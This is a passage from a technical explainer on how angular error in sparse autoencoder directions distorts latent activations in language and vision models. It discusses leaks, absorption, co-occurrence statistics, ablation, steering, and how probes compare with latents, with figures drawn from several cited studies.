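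Agreement between activations may be a better guide to accuracy than agreement between directions. In Choi and colleagues' artificial experiments, the correlation between agreement and true recovery was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. On two vision and two language models, their method improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for activations, compared with the average of six SAE designs. If the artificial result holds for these models, the method's activations are closer to the true ones, but there is no way to check this on the language models.

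### Weak activations and text descriptions

A tilt towards another feature and ordinary interference can both make a latent's weak activations less specific than its strong ones, the tilt often by adding weak spurious activations, so this pattern alone doesn't establish a tilt. We can see the effect of interference in the earlier estimate for *SynthSAEBench*, using an exact direction and a feature that is present on 1% of inputs and whose strength varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The feature is present about 96% of the time when the reading is 4, 73% when it is 3.5, and only 25% when it is 3.

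Checking what the inputs that cause spurious activations have in common is more informative than counting the activations. Random interference comes from many features, so these inputs should have little in common, whereas a latent tilted towards one feature should often activate weakly on inputs containing that feature. The same pattern could also occur without any angular error if that feature overlaps with the latent's own feature in the model.

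Common evaluations mix weak and strong activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model described each latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples. Another model used the description to classify 50 inputs that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 that didn't. The average accuracy was 0.90 for a trained BatchTopK SAE, so on average at most a fifth of the activating inputs failed to match the description, even if all the mistakes were on those inputs. The SAE whose decoder directions had to stay within 37° of random ones scored 0.88, so the test can't detect large angular errors.

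Korznikov and colleagues also compared activation strengths for the vision model CLIP. For rarely active latents, they looked at images from the top of the activation range and from its 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles. Some latents in two layers represented clear concepts, but many in two other layers remained ambiguous, and trained SAEs weren't always clearly different from untrained ones. The researchers didn't score each strength separately, so the comparison doesn't measure how quickly specificity falls as activations weaken.

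Text descriptions are too coarse to reveal moderate tilts. Paulo and Belrose show two matched latents with a cosine of about 0.75, or 41° apart, whose descriptions both refer to percent signs after numbers. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of such descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.58 and 1 averaged 8.3, while pairs with cosines below 0.11 averaged 1.7. So descriptions can separate related latents from unrelated ones, but latents with similar descriptions can still differ by an angle large enough to cause serious activation errors.

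Other problems can look like angular error in all of these tests:

- If the SAE has no latent for a feature, that feature can activate other latents through ordinary overlap. Training may also tilt a latent towards it, so a missing feature and a tilt often occur together.
- If a feature is curved, two runs can place their latents at different points along it. With latents 20° apart, a latent's nearest counterpart could be up to 10° away even if both runs represent the curve equally well.
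- If a description is too narrow, correct activations will look spurious. A latent for bridges will seem unreliable to someone who believes that it stands for one famous bridge.

### An experiment with controlled angles

A literature search found no study that rotates an SAE's directions by chosen angles and measures the resulting activations. Herman and Strohmer ran similar simulations, but with random dictionaries, the lasso instead of a trained encoder, and tilts of at most about 6°. *Sanity Checks* limits the angle from a random starting direction, not the angle from a feature. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers a dictionary that depends on an angle α, but uses it to prove a bound on the lasso's loss, not on its activations.

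The experiment could start from the true dictionary of *SynthSAEBench* and rotate every direction by 5°, 10°, 20° and 40°. At each angle, it would need to test tilts in random directions, towards each feature's nearest neighbour, towards a common feature, and towards a single direction for all latents. The unrotated dictionary would show how much error comes from interference alone.

For each dictionary, researchers could then compare a tied encoder, a solver such as FISTA, and a separate encoder trained with the rotated decoder held fixed. They would record how often each latent fires without its feature, how often it fails to fire when the feature is present, and how far its activation is from the feature's true strength. Adding up the activations of neighbouring latents would show whether the feature was lost or split among them.

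According to the earlier calculations, the error with a tied encoder should appear mainly in the tilted latent, and a random tilt of 10° should make little difference. With a solver, the error should move to other latents and grow with the square root of the number of active features. The calculations don't predict what a separately trained encoder would do. Most SAEs have separate encoders, so testing them is the most useful part of the experiment.

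A similar test on a language model would be harder to interpret. Researchers could rotate a trained latent's direction and measure how the activations change. But the original direction may already be wrong, in which case some rotations would bring it closer to the feature's true direction. The test would measure how sensitive the activations are to the angle, but not how accurate they were before the rotation.

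## How should a latent's activation be read when its direction may be wrong?

People usually use an SAE's activations to infer that a feature is present, that it is absent, that it occurs with another feature, or that it has a certain strength. In a language model, nobody can check these inferences against the true code, but we can consider what else could have produced the same activations. The alternatives differ for each inference.

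| Reading | What can make it wrong | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature B is present | A stronger feature leaks into latent B | Work out how much of B's activation its strong neighbours explain |
| Feature B is absent | Another latent carries the feature, or no latent does | Train a probe on labelled examples; ablate the latents that did fire |
| A and B occur together | One feature sets off both latents | Find inputs with only one of the two features; raise the threshold |
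| Feature B has strength 3 | Shrinkage, leaks, or division among latents | Refit the strengths; add up near-duplicates |

Concluding that a feature is absent is usually the least safe reading, because the SAE may have no latent for it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in GPT-2 small. In its sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a book to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". Removing either name from one attention head's activations changes the model's preference by a similar amount. Yet over a wide range of training settings, SAEs learned latents for many of the recipients' names but few of the givers' names. The recipient features were slightly stronger, and when the researchers weakened them, SAEs found more of the giver features.

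A latent can also switch off when the input becomes more specific. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put up to five compatible adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns and compared which latents were active on the noun as adjectives were added. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should stay on. Wide enough SAEs roughly did this on toy data, but in language models the changes in active latents didn't match people's sense of how much the concept had changed. However, the model's representation of "shovel" may change after "yellow", so a latent that switches off hasn't necessarily missed its feature.

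### Latent A at 8, latent B at 1.2

Suppose latent A fires at 8 and latent B at 1.2, and latent B's direction may be off by 10°. Assume a tied encoder without biases, perpendicular features, and an exact direction for latent A. If latent B's direction tilts straight towards feature A, then feature A alone would make latent B fire at 8 × sin 10°, or about 1.4. This is more than 1.2, so latent B's activation alone doesn't show that feature B is present.

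It doesn't show that feature B is absent either. The 1.4 is the maximum leak, and even a leak of 1.2 requires the tilt to point within about 30° of feature A. A random tilt of 10° in 768 dimensions would typically leak only 0.05. So the conclusion depends on whether training is likely to have tilted latent B towards feature A, for example because the two features are correlated.

If latent B's activation is 3 instead, feature A can account for at most 1.4 of it, so at least 1.6 must come from something else. Feature A could account for all of it only if the tilt were at least 22°. If we know that the tilt is instead towards a feature C at right angles to A, then feature A contributes nothing even to an activation of 1.2, though feature C might contribute if it is present.

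Other active features also add background interference to latent B's reading. If 33 of them are active at strength 3, in random directions, the typical error they add is 0.62. The table gives the probability that feature B is present, assuming that B is present on 1% of such inputs and that its latent always reaches the level in question when B is present.

| Latent B's reading | Tilt straight towards A | Tilt elsewhere |
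|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | 2% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 68% | over 99% |

With the tilt towards A, a reading of 1.2 barely changes the initial 1% probability that feature B is active. Even without that tilt, the same reading is more likely to come from interference than from feature B, because feature B is rare.

### Checking the weak activation

The first step is to list the latents whose decoder directions are closest to B's and check which of them fired on this input. In the example, the leak from A is 8 times the cosine between the two directions, so a cosine of 0.15 would account for all of the 1.2, while a cosine of 0.02 would account for only 0.16. If the SAE has a separate encoder, the inner product of B's encoder direction and A's decoder direction replaces the cosine, because latent A's part of the reconstruction adds 8 times that inner product to B's reading.

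Cosine similarity often identifies the main latent for a concept. When *A is for Absorption* compared latents with a probe for each first letter, one or two latents stood out for every letter. But the absorbing latent for "short" was easy to overlook because its cosine with the probe was low. A low cosine between two latents can also be misleading. If latents A and B have both rotated by 10° in the same direction, they are still perpendicular, but feature A produces a reading of about 1.4 on latent B.

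The next step is to plot B's activation against A's on inputs where A fires at different strengths, to see whether A predicts B. A leak makes B rise in proportion to A, by about 0.15 for each unit of A in the example. If B is often inactive when A is at 8, a fixed leak is a poor explanation.

The case for this test comes from the reading formula rather than from experiments. The test fails when two features occur together with linked strengths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built such features into *SynthSAEBench*, where the strength of a specific feature scales with that of its more general parent, so even a perfect latent for the specific feature would rise with the parent's latent. To distinguish a leak from real co-occurrence, we need inputs that contain feature A but not feature B, where a leak should still appear.

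Raising the threshold removes weak activations, which are less reliable on average. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people four examples that activated a latent to a similar degree and one that didn't activate it, and asked them to find the odd one out. People chose correctly 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations, compared with 20% by guessing. Language models doing the same task were less accurate on weak activations but still well above chance. A high threshold therefore discards information. It also can't remove every leak, since a feature A with strength 20 could leak 3.5.

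Paulo and Belrose also tried sets in which all five examples activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its range. A language model picked out one weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time, but did worse than guessing when picking out one strong example among four weak ones. If activation measured only the degree of one feature, the two tasks should be about equally easy. Perhaps the weak examples have too little in common for the strong one to stand out.

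A second training run can reveal a random tilt, because the matching latent should tilt differently and not activate on this input. Repeating an intervention across runs is better still. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) identified latents with the same physical roles in four SAEs. Removing the latent that supports brightness changed the error in the predicted direction by 12° to 15° in every run, while removing the others changed it by 0.05° or less. But runs can also agree because they share an error. Makelov and colleagues found that many latents split a two-valued attribute in GPT-2 small, and that these latents were similar across seeds, and even across training datasets, more often than chance would explain.

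Solving for the code again removes the leak if only latent B is tilted, but a tilt in latent A can then cause a false activation in latent B, as in the earlier two-feature example. An activation is therefore better evidence if it appears with both methods. The exception is the pair that has rotated together, for which both methods give about 1.4. If the whole dictionary is poor, as in the larger experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, solving for the code again can't correct for it.

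A limited version of re-solving, useful for reading strengths, keeps the latents that fired and refits only their activations to reduce the reconstruction error. When Bal did this in a toy model, the activations of an SAE trained with a penalty on total activation rose by 22.5% on average, so the original values had been too low. In a TopK SAE, the average didn't change. But refitting can't correct a wrong choice of latents.

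Suppose latent B has near-duplicates. Reading them one at a time understates the feature, because they share its activation. Makelov and colleagues define a contribution that we can add up:

weight of latent i = f_i d_i·(x̂ − b_dec) / ‖x̂ − b_dec‖².

The vector x̂ − b_dec is the sum of the terms f_i d_i, so the weights of all the latents add up to 1. If two latents tilted 10° to opposite sides of a feature each fire at 0.51, and nothing else is active, each has a weight of 0.5. The length of the sum of the group's vectors f_i d_i is an estimate of the feature's strength, and in this example it is about 1.

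*A is for Absorption* describes a Gemma Scope SAE in which separate latents fired for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l". A classifier that used two latents detected the letter much better than a classifier that used only one. But summing the latents' activations hides the real difference between capital and lowercase letters.

Where labelled examples exist, we can train a supervised probe, usually logistic regression on the raw activations, and check whether the latent agrees with it. In tests on identifying first letters, no Gemma Scope latent matched the probe's F1 score. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues found a similar result in a model trained on chess games, where the true board is known. Linear probes reconstructed the board with a score of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the best SAEs.

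Probes can also be wrong, especially when two features always occur together in the training examples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes on artificial data that omitted certain combinations of features, then tested them on those combinations. With up to 500 features, the probes' accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for classical dictionary learning. A good score also doesn't prove that the model computes the property. In the chess study, probes on an untrained model scored 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the move number.

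Suppose latent B has an activation of 1.2 when latent A is near 8, and the inner product of B's encoder direction and A's decoder direction is 0.14. A then accounts for about 1.1 of the 1.2. If B also fires on nearly every input where A is near 8, including inputs that clearly lack feature B, and drops to zero when we solve for the code again, its activation is no evidence that feature B is present. If the inner product is instead close to zero and B fires on only a few of the inputs where A is near 8, a leak from A is unlikely. We would then need a probe or an intervention to tell feature B from background interference.

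### What ablation and steering can get wrong

Ablating a latent may change nothing either because the model doesn't use the feature or because the latent was already at zero. On the word "short", ablating the "starts with S" latent changed nothing, although the model can identify the first letter. Ablating the "short" latent lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by no more than 0.5. Anyone who reports a zero effect should therefore also report how often the latent fired.

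In Bal's toy model, ablation and steering disagreed for features that pointed opposite to their matched latent. The latent never fired for these features, so ablating it did nothing, but pushing activations along its direction, with the correct sign, changed the target feature 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. When Bal applied the same audit to a public GPT-2 SAE, only 7 of 83 concepts had a reasonably close latent, and one of those latents never fired for its concept.

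Even a large ablation effect doesn't show that a latent's activation measures the feature's strength. In the neutrino model, both raising and lowering the brightness latent's activation made the prediction worse. The model depended on the natural value, and a higher activation didn't act simply as a "brighter" signal in the part that predicts direction.

Steering uses the decoder direction, so a good encoder can't compensate for a tilt in it. Adding 10 units along a direction tilted by 10° adds about 1.7 units perpendicular to the true direction. If that component lies along another feature's direction, the model's behaviour may change because of that feature instead of the intended one, and stronger steering makes this side effect larger.

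Shi and colleagues summarise a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that scored steering from 0 to 2. SAE latents averaged 0.165, compared with 0.239 for directions computed from the difference between two groups of examples and 0.894 for prompting the model. Angular error needn't be the main cause of the low SAE score, because SAEs did much better when other researchers chose the latents with supervised labels instead of automatic labels, though still worse than prompting.

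Inconsistent steering effects don't prove that a latent's direction is tilted, either. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a latent can have a coherent effect without pushing the output the same way in every context.

Some intervention tests can detect poor directions. Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents to try to change one attribute of a sentence, such as a name. Exchanging a single direction computed from labels gave the intended answer more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained on the task could make some of these edits with two to six latents. SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more, and did about as well as task SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random. This test is therefore more demanding than the editing score in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which barely distinguished trained directions from nearly random ones.

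### False and missing co-occurrences

A leak can make two independent features appear almost perfectly correlated. In the earlier case, feature A occurs on 20% of inputs, feature B occurs independently on 1%, and a tilt makes latent B fire when either feature is present. The φ coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is 0 for the features but 0.98 for their latents.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses φ to measure how much latents fire together, because φ adjusts for how often each latent fires. That adjustment can't remove a leak, since latent B does fire on nearly the same inputs as latent A. A threshold above the largest leak would bring φ back to about 0 if feature B is always stronger than the threshold. Computing co-occurrence at several thresholds is therefore worthwhile.

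Absorption has the opposite effect. In one toy model from *A is for Absorption*, a general feature is active on 25% of inputs and a specific feature on 5%, always alongside the general one. The features' φ is 0.40. If the general latent stays off whenever the specific latent fires, the latents' φ is −0.11, so the features wrongly appear to occur together less often than chance.

An SAE can also merge two features that often occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a single latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". A count of co-active latents would then miss the most common combination.

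### When to use a latent and when to use a probe

If the concept is known in advance and labelled examples exist, a probe usually detects it better than a latent does. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The study added SAE classifiers, trained on up to 128 latents, to a set of ordinary methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each task. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen for 14 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

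Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no consistent improvement when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. They had expected SAEs to help in these settings because a classifier could start from meaningful concepts. SAE classifiers also often did worse than logistic regression when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language. These classifiers combine many latents, so a single latent is likely to be an even weaker detector. Missed features are a particular problem for a safety monitor that has to catch every case of some behaviour, because there is no warning when a latent does not activate.

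SAEs can suggest candidate concepts when nobody knows which one to look for, which these comparisons don't measure. Probes can't do this because they need a target. Strong activations are a reasonable place to start the search, and screening latents can shorten it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that finding one interpretable latent in SAEs for the protein model Boltz-1 took 8.3 evaluations on average. Keeping only latents with a high stability score reduced this to 1.6 but excluded 59% of the interpretable ones.

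Readable latents can also reveal why a classifier fails. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". Of the eight latents it used, one responded to living rooms and another to scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant latent slightly improved the results on altered inputs.

The best argument for SAEs comes from researchers treating a latent's label as a hypothesis and testing it by intervention. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues on a classifier that was meant to identify professions but had learned to use gender. A person read the labels of 67 latents in Pythia-70M that affected the classifier and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24% to 76%, while removing the same number of random latents changed nothing. The individual directions didn't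 have to be exact, because the researchers measured the effect of the whole edit. The researchers didn't compare this edit with removing a gender direction learned from labels, so the experiment shows that the latents were useful but not that an SAE was the best tool.
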